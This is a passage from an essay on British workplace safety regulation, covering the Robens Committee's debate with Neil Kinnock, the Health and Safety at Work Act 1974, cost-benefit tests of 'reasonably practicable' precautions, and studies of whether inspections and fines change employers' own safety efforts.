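Dudley Smith, the junior employment minister, replied that he thought Kinnock's approach would prolong people's fatalism about accidents, an argument close to the Committee's own theory. But he also promised much stiffer penalties and the new notices that the Committee had recommended. By then the two sides agreed on heavier penalties for breaking safety law, but they still disagreed about the number of inspectors and how far voluntary codes should replace law.

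### The accidents that employers did not report

The missing accident reports are perhaps the plainest evidence that many employers ignored the law. Employers had to tell the Factory Inspectorate about any accident that kept a worker away for more than three days, which took some paperwork but no new machinery. The Ministry of Labour's two surveys had found that about two in five of these accidents went unreported, although the government sent factories a leaflet about the duty between the two. Factories with fewer than 100 people, which employed a third of the factory workforce, failed to report half. The Committee used a more cautious estimate, from a survey of manufacturing, that more than a quarter went unreported.

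Sirrs concludes from the surveys that many employers did not know their duties. That would support the Committee's complaint that ordinary managers could not understand the law. But the leaflet had made little difference, which, unless most managers never read it, suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. Employers also had little reason to fear being caught, because an inspector might not visit for years and could easily miss an old injury.

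The surveys are some evidence against the idea that employers left safety to the inspectors. An employer who relied on inspectors would have had a good reason to tell them about accidents, but many employers seem either to have preferred that the Inspectorate didn't know or not to have thought about it at all. This evidence is fairly weak, because an employer might vaguely assume that the government was taking care of safety and still not bother with its forms.

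### The threat that produced safety committees

Governments had encouraged factories to set up joint safety committees since 1927. In 1956 a national council of union and employer representatives called for more of them, and in the early 1960s the Ministry of Labour promoted them as part of a campaign for "industrial self-help". But a 1964 survey found that the largest firms, which should have been the best organised, had fewer safety committees than in 1956.

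The TUC had supported the voluntary approach, but in 1964 it called for compulsion. The British Employers' Confederation, which later became part of the CBI, objected that a legal requirement would undermine existing voluntary efforts. The Ministry was not convinced, and privately described industry's commitment as "open to serious doubt". In July 1966 it told Parliament that progress had been "extremely disappointing" and threatened to legislate.

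By 1969 the number of factories with committees had risen by 63 per cent, to 9,487. Sirrs gives 9,847, probably because two digits changed places. The Committee reported that these covered nearly 70 per cent of the workers in factories with more than 50 people. Kinnock told the Commons that only 8 per cent of workplaces had a committee, but both figures could be right because most workplaces were small.

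After almost forty years of encouragement, 5,826 factories had committees, and another 3,661 set them up in three years under threat of legislation. This faster growth is some of the best evidence for the critics, and it counts against the employers' claim that compulsion would damage voluntary effort. Other factors, such as the self-help campaign, may have contributed, but the campaign had been running for several years without much success.

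A law might not have worked as well as the threat of one. While the minister was threatening to legislate, firms could hope to avoid regulation by acting first. Once Parliament had passed a law, they would have lost that incentive, and inspectors would have had to make reluctant firms comply.

Barbara Castle's 1970 bill would have carried out the threat by letting recognised unions appoint safety representatives in any factory with at least ten workers. The representatives could have required the employer to form a committee if the factory had more than 100 workers. After the bill fell, backbenchers introduced similar ones in 1971, 1972 and 1973.

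The Committee recommended a general duty to consult workers, although the CBI had told it that "compulsory joint consultation" was a contradiction in terms. It left the arrangements to each firm because it thought a fixed pattern would be too rigid. It admitted that inspectors could not strictly enforce such a duty, but hoped that workers could use it to put pressure on employers. Prentice thought this much too weak. Given what had happened since 1956, he had reason to doubt that firms would do much without a definite requirement.

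### Whether employers and workers want the same thing

The Committee trusted consultation partly because it believed that employers and workers had "a greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters, and it saw no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety. In *The Hazards of Work* (1973), Patrick Kinnersly called the idea of a shared interest "a dangerous myth", according to Sirrs, and connected it with the fiction that carelessness causes most accidents. Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government* (1995), thought that the Committee's wish for co-operation had given it an "almost starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement.

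Hardly any employer wants a worker to be hurt, but employers and workers don't bear the same costs. Suppose a guard costs £300 a year and would prevent one injury a year that costs the firm £200 and the worker £1,000. The worker would want the guard, but a firm that counted only its own costs would not buy it. They would have something to bargain about, even if the Committee thought bargaining over safety was not legitimate. The Committee's claim was only comparative, however, and employers and workers probably do agree more about safety than about wages.

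The Committee accepted the critics' reasoning on noise. Avebury quoted its view that "cost and competition factors" made a voluntary code unlikely to work quickly enough without legislation. About 600,000 people worked in noise that could damage their hearing. A firm that paid for quieter machinery risked losing business to rivals that did not, and deafness developed too slowly to cause much alarm. The Committee treated noise as a special case, but harmful dust could present the same problem, because controlling it also cost money and the diseases it caused could take years to appear.

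Kinnock's position was less one-sided than his best lines suggest. Workers did not always put safety first either, and he remembered a colleague who said losing a little finger had paid for a family holiday in Italy. He also criticised workers who thought protective clothing was unmanly, and he accepted that bad law might give a grudging employer an excuse.

The historian Arthur McIvor later described the emphasis on apathy as a way of blaming the victim. Sirrs replies that the Committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. Ashton makes a similar defence and adds that the Committee meant a structured form of self-regulation, with legal duties backed by inspectors. These are good answers to the charge that the Committee blamed workers, but they don't address the objection from Kinnock, who also blamed employers and thought the Committee had misunderstood why they behaved as they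 did.

Steve Tombs and David Whyte made a different objection in *A Deadly Consensus* (2010). They argued that the Robens approach depended on government, employers and unions all doing their part, and would fail if budget cuts stopped the inspectorate from enforcing the law properly. They also thought it had provided a model for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. This is a serious objection to the system that followed, but the Committee's account of factories in 1970 could be correct even if later governments misused its ideas.

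### Why apathy cannot settle the argument

A factory in 1970 might have had a missing guard, no safety plan and a manager who had never asked the workers about hazards. The Committee would say the manager had come to think of safety as a matter for rules and inspectors, while Kinnock would say the manager had little to lose. Britain had a great many rules and very small penalties, so both theories predict apathy there, and finding more apathetic managers would not have shown which theory was right.

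The theories make different predictions only when enforcement changes. If inspectors began to visit some factories more often and made breaches expensive, Kinnock would expect those firms to do more for themselves. The Committee's theory implies that they would do less, or at least nothing beyond what the inspectors checked. Accidents might fall under either theory, because inspectors could find and remove hazards while managers remained as passive as before. Injuries that inspectors could do little to prevent directly, such as strains from lifting, would be a better test. If these also fell, the firms had probably started to manage safety better.

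It would also matter whether visits or penalties had changed, since frequent advice and heavy fines might have opposite effects. Both theories could then be partly right. Britain's experience in the 1960s cannot distinguish between the two, because the Factory Inspectorate grew by more than half while breaking the law still cost employers very little.

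## The 1974 Act: broad duties on those who create the risk

Neil Kinnock attacked the Committee's diagnosis in 1973 but later helped pass the law based on it. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* recounts that a Conservative government introduced the legislation and a Labour one passed it. According to Ashton, Jenny Bacon, an official who worked on the bill, remembered Kinnock as a staunch supporter who won over many opponents. The Act put broad duties on employers, as the Committee wanted, but Kinnock's support is understandable because the Act also gave inspectors much stronger powers, which critics of weak enforcement could welcome.

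### Who owes what to whom

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places a general duty on employers to protect their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty includes safe machinery and systems of work, safe handling of substances, safe premises, a healthy working environment, and the information, training and supervision employees need. Training and supervision had been the largest gap in the old law, and after 1974 an employer who neglected them could be committing a crime.

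The drafters took much of this from the common law, under which injured workers could already sue a negligent employer. The Act made a similar duty part of criminal law, so inspectors could enforce it before anyone got hurt. It applied to almost every employer, including the hospitals and schools that no inspectorate had covered. Eurofound's *The Health and Safety at Work Act after 25 years* (1999) describes the 8 million newly covered people as mainly public service workers.

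Section 3 protects people whom the employer does not employ, such as visitors, neighbours and another firm's workers. It is so broad that officials have struggled to decide how far it extends. Myers, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, mention deaths in custody and doctors' clinical judgements among the difficult cases. In 1975 the Employment Secretary, Michael Foot, wrote a letter setting out where the new inspectorate should and should not concentrate. Section 3 originally placed duties on all self-employed people too, but since 2015 it has done so only for those doing work specified in regulations.

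Section 6 places duties on makers and suppliers. A manufacturer of a machine for use at work must test it as far as necessary, research its risks and tell buyers how to use it safely. But the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests that someone else has done, "in so far as it is reasonable" to rely on the results. This rule is more carefully worded than the Committee's general warnings about leaving safety to others. A firm may use an outsider's tests, but it still has to decide whether they are good enough for its own product.

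Employees must take reasonable care and co-operate with their employer. Myers and colleagues say people often misread this as giving workers and managers equal responsibility, when the main duty remains the employer's. Under section 37, a court can convict a director personally if the company committed an offence with the director's consent or connivance, or through the director's neglect. This personal liability gave directors a strong reason to look first to their own attitudes, as the Committee had said employers must.

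The Act also requires employers to write down their general safety policy and how they will carry it out, revise the document when appropriate and show it to their employees. The Committee had suggested exempting firms with fewer than ten workers. Parliament left exemptions to regulations, which set the threshold at five.

At first the new authorities refused to give firms a template for this policy. They believed its value lay in the thinking a firm did to produce it, and they didn't want managers to copy out a form. They were applying the Committee's theory by withholding help so that employers would not leave the work to officials. It is unclear whether firms thought any harder as a result. In the 1990s the authorities changed course and published guidance, mainly for small and medium-sized firms.

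### What "reasonably practicable" means

No employer can guarantee that nobody will be hurt, and the Act limits its general duties with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ashton describes these words as the concession needed to get the duties into the Act. Their meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Robens later chaired the Board.

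The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of the Act, quotes the judgment in its staff guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). According to the guidance, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would obviously be justified.

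In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case. But under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has shown that the employer left people exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

An employer prosecuted for sending a worker onto a fragile roof with nothing to stop a fall has to show that boards, nets or some other way of doing the job would have required a grossly disproportionate effort. That will be very difficult for an employer who never considered the alternatives. The prosecutor does not have to design a better method or work out what it would cost.

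In February 1975 the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to move the burden of proof under section 40 back to the prosecution. Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would "already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what they could practicably do (Hansard, 1975). Employers also usually know far more than inspectors about their own processes and what changing them would cost. However, an employer who took every reasonable step but cannot prove it may be convicted. LRB Consulting's *Section 40 is not your friend* notes that the section has survived challenge in the Court of Appeal.

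The rule addresses displacement of responsibility fairly directly. An employer cannot show that nothing more was practicable just by telling the court that an inspector visited and raised no objection, so leaving safety to the inspector becomes a legal risk. But this will only worry employers who think they might be prosecuted. At the 1970 rate of prosecution, many managers could have ignored section 40 with little risk. The Committee's aim of making employers think for themselves therefore depended partly on the critics' remedy of stronger enforcement.

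### What a precaution is worth

A calculation shows how much the law can require. Suppose 20 people work beside a process that has a 1 in 200 chance each year of killing one of them. New controls would reduce this chance to 1 in 1,000. They would cost £120,000 to install and £8,000 a year to run, an average of £20,000 a year over their ten-year life.

The controls would prevent 0.004 deaths a year, or one every 250 years. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is mostly financial losses such as lost output.

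| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of the controls | £20,000 |
| Value of the deaths prevented (0.004 × £2,264,000) | £9,056 |
| Three times that value | £27,168 |
| Employer's own saving (0.004 × £111,200) | £445 |

The controls cost 2.2 times as much as the harm they prevent, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. But the legal test gives more weight to safety. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views by the pipeline operators' association, expresses the test as a ratio. A firm may reject a precaution if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor".

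The courts have not said what this factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear specialists started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they used 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. These figures came from HSE's evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. With a factor of 3, the employer in the example would have to spend up to £27,168 a year, so the law would require the controls.

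The last row of the table shows why a legal duty is needed. HSE estimates that a death costs the employer only £111,200 on average. A firm that considered only this cost would pay no more than £445 a year to prevent these deaths, but the law can require it to spend about 60 times as much. Kinnock complained about the gap between what neglect costs the firm and what it costs everyone else, and that gap is still very large.

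The result also depends on what the firm chooses to count. If the controls cost £40,000 a year, the ratio would be 4.4 and the employer could probably refuse them. But suppose they would also prevent one injury every ten years serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a week. HSE values such an injury at £45,600, so counting it would raise the yearly benefit to £13,616 and lower the ratio to 2.9. The employer would then have to buy the controls.

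A firm that wants to avoid spending money can therefore get the answer it wants by leaving something out of its cost-benefit analysis. HSE tells firms to test how far the result changes with their assumptions, particularly if they are using it to reject a precaution. It does not accept the analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. Most employers will never do such an analysis, because HSE decides the great majority of cases by comparing a firm's precautions with good practice.

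### Codes, notices and the new authorities

Approved codes of practice give employers practical detail without binding them to one method. Under section 17 of the Act, breaking a code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that an employer did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court will treat the employer as having breached its legal duty on that point unless the employer shows that it met the duty in another way.

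The Committee wanted codes to replace regulations wherever possible. Myers and colleagues report that, in practice, the authorities mostly issued codes to support regulations. Later they relied more on ordinary guidance, which was quicker to write.

Parliament also adopted the two notices that the Committee had proposed, and made it a crime to ignore either. Under section 21, an inspector can serve an improvement notice on anyone they think is breaking safety law, or has broken it and will probably do so again. The notice must name the provision and give reasons. Under section 22, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice to stop an activity that they think carries a risk of serious injury.

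The number of notices grew into the thousands, whereas there were only twelve applications to magistrates in 1970. Few employers appealed, and few of those who did won. Myers and colleagues call the notices very effective. They are former HSE officials and may favour the system, but the numbers alone show that inspectors found the new powers much easier to use. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* reminds inspectors that the same facts may lead to both a notice and a prosecution.

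The Committee had wanted a single national authority, but Parliament created two bodies. The Health and Safety Commission dates from 1974 and the Health and Safety Executive from 1975 (Ashton, Eves and colleagues, *Reflections on Robens*). Ministers chose three members of the Commission after consulting employers' organisations and three after consulting unions, and they also consulted local authorities. The Commission developed policy and proposed regulations. The Executive employed the inspectors, and section 18 made it responsible for enforcement except where the law gave the job to someone else, such as a local authority.

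The Act barred the Health and Safety Commission from intervening in individual enforcement decisions, so the employers' representatives on it could help shape the rules but could not stop an inspector from enforcing them. The Commission and the Health and Safety Executive merged in 2008.

### One machine under both systems

Consider a workshop with eight employees and a metal-cutting machine. Its moving parts can trap a hand, and it sometimes throws out fragments.

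Under section 14 of the Factories Act 1961, the owner had to recognise that a machine's moving parts were dangerous and fence them. The duty was absolute, so the owner could not plead that a fence cost too much. If the inspector found no fence, he wrote that dangerous parts "were not securely fenced, contrary to" section 14(1), and the owner knew exactly what to fix. But section 14 did not cover fragments thrown out by the machine.

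Under section 2 of the 1974 Act, the owner must find every way the machine might hurt someone, including fragments, noise, poor training and the habit of removing the guard to clear a jam. The owner must estimate how likely and how serious each injury would be, then consider possible remedies, such as a better guard, a screen, a switch that stops the machine when the guard is open, or a different machine. The owner may reject a remedy only if its cost or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

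The inspector has to judge whether the owner has missed a hazard, whether the precautions will work and whether a further one would be reasonable. If the owner appeals against a notice, the inspector must defend that judgement before a tribunal. HSE admits that these decisions can be difficult. To make them easier, it expects firms to follow recognised good practice or show that their own method is at least as effective.

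A large manufacturer may prefer this system, because its engineers can find a cheaper or safer solution than any on an official list. The owner of a small workshop loses a clear instruction and can no longer be sure when the job is done. Such an owner may never have seen the injury they are supposed to foresee, and may have to pay a consultant for guidance that the old rule provided free. The conscientious manager in the Committee's theory does better under a general duty only if they can find the hazards.

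The 1974 Act gives workers wider protection, but its duty is weaker than the old one for the moving parts of machines, because the owner can argue that a safeguard costs too much.

Guidance gives small firms back much of what they lost, but it also gives owners another list to follow without much thought. The new law also left the problem the Committee had identified, that the legal minimum becomes the target. HSE says that a firm that has set itself a higher standard may go back to the accepted one. The general duty covers more hazards than the old rules, but a firm can still choose to do no more than comply.

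Section 14 of the Factories Act stayed in force alongside the 1974 Act's general duties until new regulations on work equipment replaced it in the 1990s. Brightmine's *Health and safety* lists the repeal of most of the remaining Factories Act among the changes for April 2014. The Trades Union Congress had warned the Committee that standards "would suffer" if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. This prediction was never properly tested, because inspectors still had many specific rules to enforce.

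### Where the law departed from the Committee

The Committee had recommended a general duty to consult workers, and Parliament went further. The Act let ministers make regulations under which recognised unions could appoint safety representatives, and unions gained that right in 1977. Employers had to consult these representatives and, in cases specified by regulations, set up a safety committee if the representatives asked for one. These provisions were close to those in Barbara Castle's 1970 bill, which never became law.

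The original Act also allowed for representatives elected by all employees, but Parliament repealed that provision in 1975. Workplaces without a recognised union did not get their own consultation rules until 1996.

The Committee argued that only influences present every day could prevent everyday accidents. Safety representatives fit this reasoning better than the Committee recognised. A representative who works on the shop floor is there every day and, unlike a manager, does not have to find the money for precautions.

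The Act's general duties imply that an employer must look for hazards, but the Act did not require a formal risk assessment. Regulations introduced that requirement for hazardous substances in 1988, and the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1992, which implemented a European directive, extended it to risks at work generally. A risk assessment rule prescribes a procedure but leaves the choice of precautions to the employer. Inspectors can easily check whether the employer has followed the procedure, though a firm can fill in the form without looking very hard for hazards.

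European law generally set more detailed rules than the Committee had wanted. A government review in 1992–93 found wide support for the 1974 framework but called safety law "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented", much as the Committee had twenty years earlier.

Section 79 of the Act was meant to put pressure on directors by letting ministers require companies to publish information about accidents in their annual reports. No minister used the power before Parliament repealed it in 1985. Using it could have shown whether publicity would make boards take more interest in safety without more inspection.

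The Committee had wanted to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, but Parliament made any breach of the general duties a crime, even a careless one. It also set no upper limit on fines in the Crown Court. Inspectors could still choose which cases to take to court. Government departments owe the same duties as other employers, but nobody can prosecute them.

These powers make the Act a poor test of self-regulation without inspection. When employers gained more freedom to choose their precautions, inspectors gained the power to stop dangerous work immediately and to examine almost any workplace risk. Parliament also brought millions more people under the law and reorganised most of the inspectorates. Any of these changes might explain any later fall in injuries.

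## Does inspection weaken or strengthen a firm's own safety effort?

Because the 1974 Act changed so much at once, the best evidence on inspection comes from outside Britain, mostly from North America, where researchers could compare similar firms that were and were not inspected. In theory, inspection could weaken or strengthen a firm's own safety effort, even if its managers weigh costs sensibly.

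### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a firm's product has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that will make it fail, and a failure would cost the firm 100. Internal checks cost 10 and reduce the chance to 5 per cent. They save the firm 15 on average, which is more than they cost, so the firm runs them.

Now suppose the government sends a free tester who catches 60 per cent of any remaining faults, which the firm repairs at no cost. The chance of failure is then 8 per cent without internal checks and 2 per cent with them. Checking now saves only 6 and still costs 10, so the firm stops checking. The chance of failure rises to 8 per cent, from 5 per cent before the government began testing.

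The government could also fine the firm 50 for each fault the tester catches. The firm could then expect to pay 6 in fines if it didn't check and 1.5 if it did. This saving of 4.5 would bring the total value of checking to 10.5, so the firm would start checking again and failures would fall to 2 per cent.

| | Firm's expected cost without checks | Firm's expected cost with checks | What the firm does | Failures |
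|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tester | 20 | 15 | Checks | 5% |
| Free tester, no fine | 8 | 12 | Stops checking | 8% |
| Free tester, fine of 50 | 14 | 13.5 | Checks | 2% |

Without a fine, the tester would do harm only if it caught between a third and three-quarters of the faults. Below that range the firm would keep checking, and above it failures would end up below 5 per cent even though the firm had stopped checking.

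A firm's own safety effort depends on how many faults it thinks the tester will catch. Suppose the manager believes the tester will catch 60 per cent of faults, when it will really catch 1 per cent. The firm stops checking, and failures rise to almost 20 per cent. If inspection seriously reduced employers' own safety efforts in British factories, it was probably because they made a similar mistake.

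Neil Kinnock's kind of firm behaves differently. If somebody else bears half the cost of a failure, checking saves the firm only 7.5, so it never checks, even when there is no tester. Testing therefore can't reduce the firm's own effort, and failures fall from 20 to 8 per cent. A fine of 80 would be enough to make this firm start checking.

The model assumes that the firm knows every cost and probability. Real managers don't, so an inspector may point out a hazard that would have been profitable to fix even without inspection. The model also leaves out habit, pride, conscience and resentment. A manager who checks for hazards because it is the right thing to do may keep checking when it is no longer profitable, or may resent a fine and do less.

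### Letting chance decide who gets a visit

Inspectors often go to firms that have just had an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to have worse records than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits, so a useless inspection can look effective.

Researchers could avoid both problems in California because the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces the agency did not choose, pairing them by industry and region. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement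 lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

The study counted compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for the authorities. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress under the same title. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so a visit can appear to increase injuries when it has only improved the records. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the government fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

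The California firms each had a single site, and most were fairly small, so the result may not hold for large companies. It also doesn't show why injuries fell. Levine suggested that firms might have corrected a violation, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Of these, only greater awareness would clearly mean that a firm's own safety effort had increased.

Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a much larger lottery to decide which of many high-injury workplaces to inspect. Researchers later followed 13,251 of the workplaces in those draws. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, reports that selection reduced injuries involving time off work by 3 per cent over about four years. About 80 per cent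 of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the estimated reduction from an inspection itself was 4 per cent. If inspections had no effect, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 7 per cent, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard.

The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger fall, of 9 per cent, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. Much of the gap probably arises because the 4 per cent estimate does not allow for later inspections of workplaces that the lottery passed over. OSHA inspected 24 per cent of them within the next three years. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance, but it is probably an underestimate.

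Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces with injury rates just above and just below a cutoff, rather than relying on the lottery. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but OSHA inspected those above the cutoff more often. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases of lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers. In the version published in 2019, they found the effect most evident in manufacturing and less evident in health services.

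In the model, testing without a fine makes failures more common. American inspections, however, seem to have reduced injuries. Some firms may still have cut back on their own checks after an inspection, but apparently not by enough to cancel the benefit.

### Where inspection made no difference

Ontario also ran a randomised trial, in which inspection had no detectable effect on injury claims. *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) followed 2,153 manufacturing firms with poor safety records, each randomly assigned an inspection, a safety consultant or neither. Injury claims fell by 10 to 12 per cent in all three groups over the next 21 months.

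One explanation is that Ontario's firms were already inspected often. The Institute for Work & Health's *The effectiveness of targeted labour inspections in occupational health and safety* (2012) reports that the province carried out 15 inspections per 1,000 workers, against 0.5 in California. During the trial year, only about 75 per cent of the firms assigned to inspection got one, while 22 per cent of the comparison firms were inspected for some other reason. Even if an inspection in Ontario had worked as well as one in California, the two groups' results would have differed by only about 5 per cent, which the trial might not have detected.

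Alternatively, an extra visit may add little once inspectors come often. That would fit the Chief Inspector's warning to the Robens Committee about diminishing returns, but it is a weaker claim than saying that inspection displaces a firm's own safety effort.

The result most favourable to displacement comes from Alberta. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of regulatory workplace safety inspections on workers' compensation claim rates*, matched inspected firms in construction, manufacturing and transport with similar uninspected ones. Inspections generally did not reduce claims. Claims fell by 28 per cent in the second year at transport firms inspected more than once, but rose by 12 per cent in the first year at inspected construction firms.

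Displacement of firms' own safety effort could explain the rise in injury claims in construction, but not the lack of effect in manufacturing. Inspections weren't randomly assigned, so inspectors may have visited builders whose work was becoming more dangerous. A visit may also have encouraged workers to claim for injuries they would otherwise not have reported.

A Norwegian trial tested the effect of inspections on harms that develop slowly. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, randomly assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to inspections, workshops with inspectors or neither. Neither the inspections nor the workshops had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. However, only 42 per cent of employees answered the first questionnaire, nearly two-thirds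 of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began within a year of the visits. The sick-leave records were more complete. Back pain and mental strain may be harder for an inspector to prevent than a machine injury.

The average result across studies is favourable to inspection, but not very informative. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies and estimated that the risk of injury was 25 per cent lower at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range from 3 to 43 per cent. Chance explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between the studies. The two newest studies alone gave a fall of 11 per cent. Most of the research was not randomised, and none of the recent studies in the review examined occupational disease, so these figures do not show whether inspectors prevent illnesses such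 as asbestosis.

### Visits with and without penalties

American and Canadian research gives some support to Kinnock and the other critics of weak enforcement. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies selected from nearly 12,000 references. According to a summary by AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, there is strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not.

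This fits the model closely, but the result may partly reflect which firms get fined. Inspectors decide whom to penalise after seeing the workplace, and the firms they fine usually have more safety problems. Those firms have more room to improve, and some would have had fewer injuries the next year anyway. Choosing firms for inspection at random doesn't remove this problem, because the fines still aren't random. The finding about visits without penalties is probably the less secure of the two, since it is harder to show that something has no effect than that it has one.

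The size of the penalty seems to matter too. Schubert and colleagues cite several studies in which penalties improved safety only when they were high. But they also cite an American study in which inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, while higher average penalties were not. That study gives some support to the Robens Committee's decision to keep advice and enforcement together.

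It is a little puzzling that American penalties work at all. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, sets out the calculation for a firm deciding whether to fix a hazard before an inspector comes. Let *C* be the cost of the fix, *B* its benefit to the firm, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of an inspection. An inspector who finds the hazard will impose the fine and also make the firm fix it. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore fix the hazard in advance if

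*C* − *B* ≤ *F* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

OSHA can visit fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 8 million workplaces it covers each year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Watson puts the average fine at about $5,000. With a 1 per cent chance of a visit, the expected fine is about $50, so a firm would accept a net cost of only about that much to avoid it. Dangerous workplaces face a higher chance of a visit, but the threat of a fine still looks too small to explain much of firms' safety effort.

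Watson argues that managers often misjudge the costs. They may have skipped some precautions that would have paid for themselves, and an inspector makes them find out. Plants fined less than $100 per worker later employed about 5 per cent more people than similar plants that inspectors had visited but not fined, and were about half as likely to close. When fines exceeded $100 per worker, employment fell slightly and the chance of closure rose by 70 per cent.

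Protecting workers from the solvent methylene chloride requires expensive air filters and monitoring, but a firm can often prevent lead poisoning among its workers by washing contaminated clothing properly, which costs little. An inspector who insists on clean clothing may leave the firm better off.

Watson measured only employment and closures, not how hard managers worked at safety, and the plants that avoided a fine may have differed in ways the matching did not capture. Still, the explanation is close to Robens's belief that wise managers would treat safety as part of efficiency, except that here the managers needed an inspector to teach them this.

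### Firms that no inspector had visited

Injuries may fall after a visit mainly because the inspector found the problems. Whether firms improve before an inspector tells them what to fix is a better test of their own safety effort.

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release to local media and trade publications whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000 (Safety+Health, *'Regulation by Shaming'*). A firm fined slightly less had probably behaved about as badly but got no press release. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to study how the publicity affected other workplaces.

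Those workplaces complied better with the law and had fewer injuries. The trade magazine JLC gives the improvement in compliance as 73 per cent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The analysis covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

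This is probably the strongest evidence against displacement. Managers who heard that officials were punishing a nearby firm had good reason to think the government was looking after safety, yet they seem to have done more themselves, even though no inspector had come to show them what was wrong.

But employers feared the publicity, and an ordinary visit with no consequences could have a quite different effect. Johnson thinks employers mainly wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. An American Economic Association article about the research notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect of publicity.

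Injuries that no safety rule covers can also indicate how much effort managers make on their own. Two American studies in Schubert and colleagues' analysis counted these injuries separately. Watson cites one of them, on Pennsylvania, as evidence that enforcement can change a plant's practices in areas the inspector was not targeting.

Other findings are less encouraging. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which companies that had broken the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. In another study, an inspection at one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. These companies may have moved their safety effort to wherever they expected an inspector. In a third study, repeat violations became more common after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees and less common at firms with 250 or more. This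 may be because a large firm with its own safety staff can make lasting changes in response to an inspector's complaint, while the owner of a small firm fixes only the immediate fault.

### Fines that backfire

The best-known evidence that outside control can weaken people's own motives comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price* (1998 draft, published in 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how many parents came late to collect their children. After four weeks, they introduced a fine for twelve weeks. According to the economics blog Today in Econ (2007), the study covered ten centres in Haifa, and the fine was 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late. More parents came late after the fine was introduced, and lateness did not go back down when it ended.

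Economists call this crowding out, where an outside reward or penalty weakens a person's own reasons for behaving well. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who set out to retest the result, summarise the usual explanation, which is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

The comparison between the day-care experiment and factories is fairly remote. Parents who paid the fine could go on being late, but an employer who pays a safety fine usually still has to fix the hazard. The parents were also individuals with a personal relationship to the teacher, whereas a firm has budgets, lawyers and insurers. The original experiment had only weekly averages for each centre, so the researchers could not follow individual parents. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) tried to improve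 on this.

The experiment suggests that a very small fine may be worse than none. Today in Econ points out that it did not test a large fine, which might have worked as economists would expect. Some British firms might have treated the small safety fines of 1970 as the price of breaking the rules, but this would be an argument for heavier fines.

### Plants that left it to the inspector

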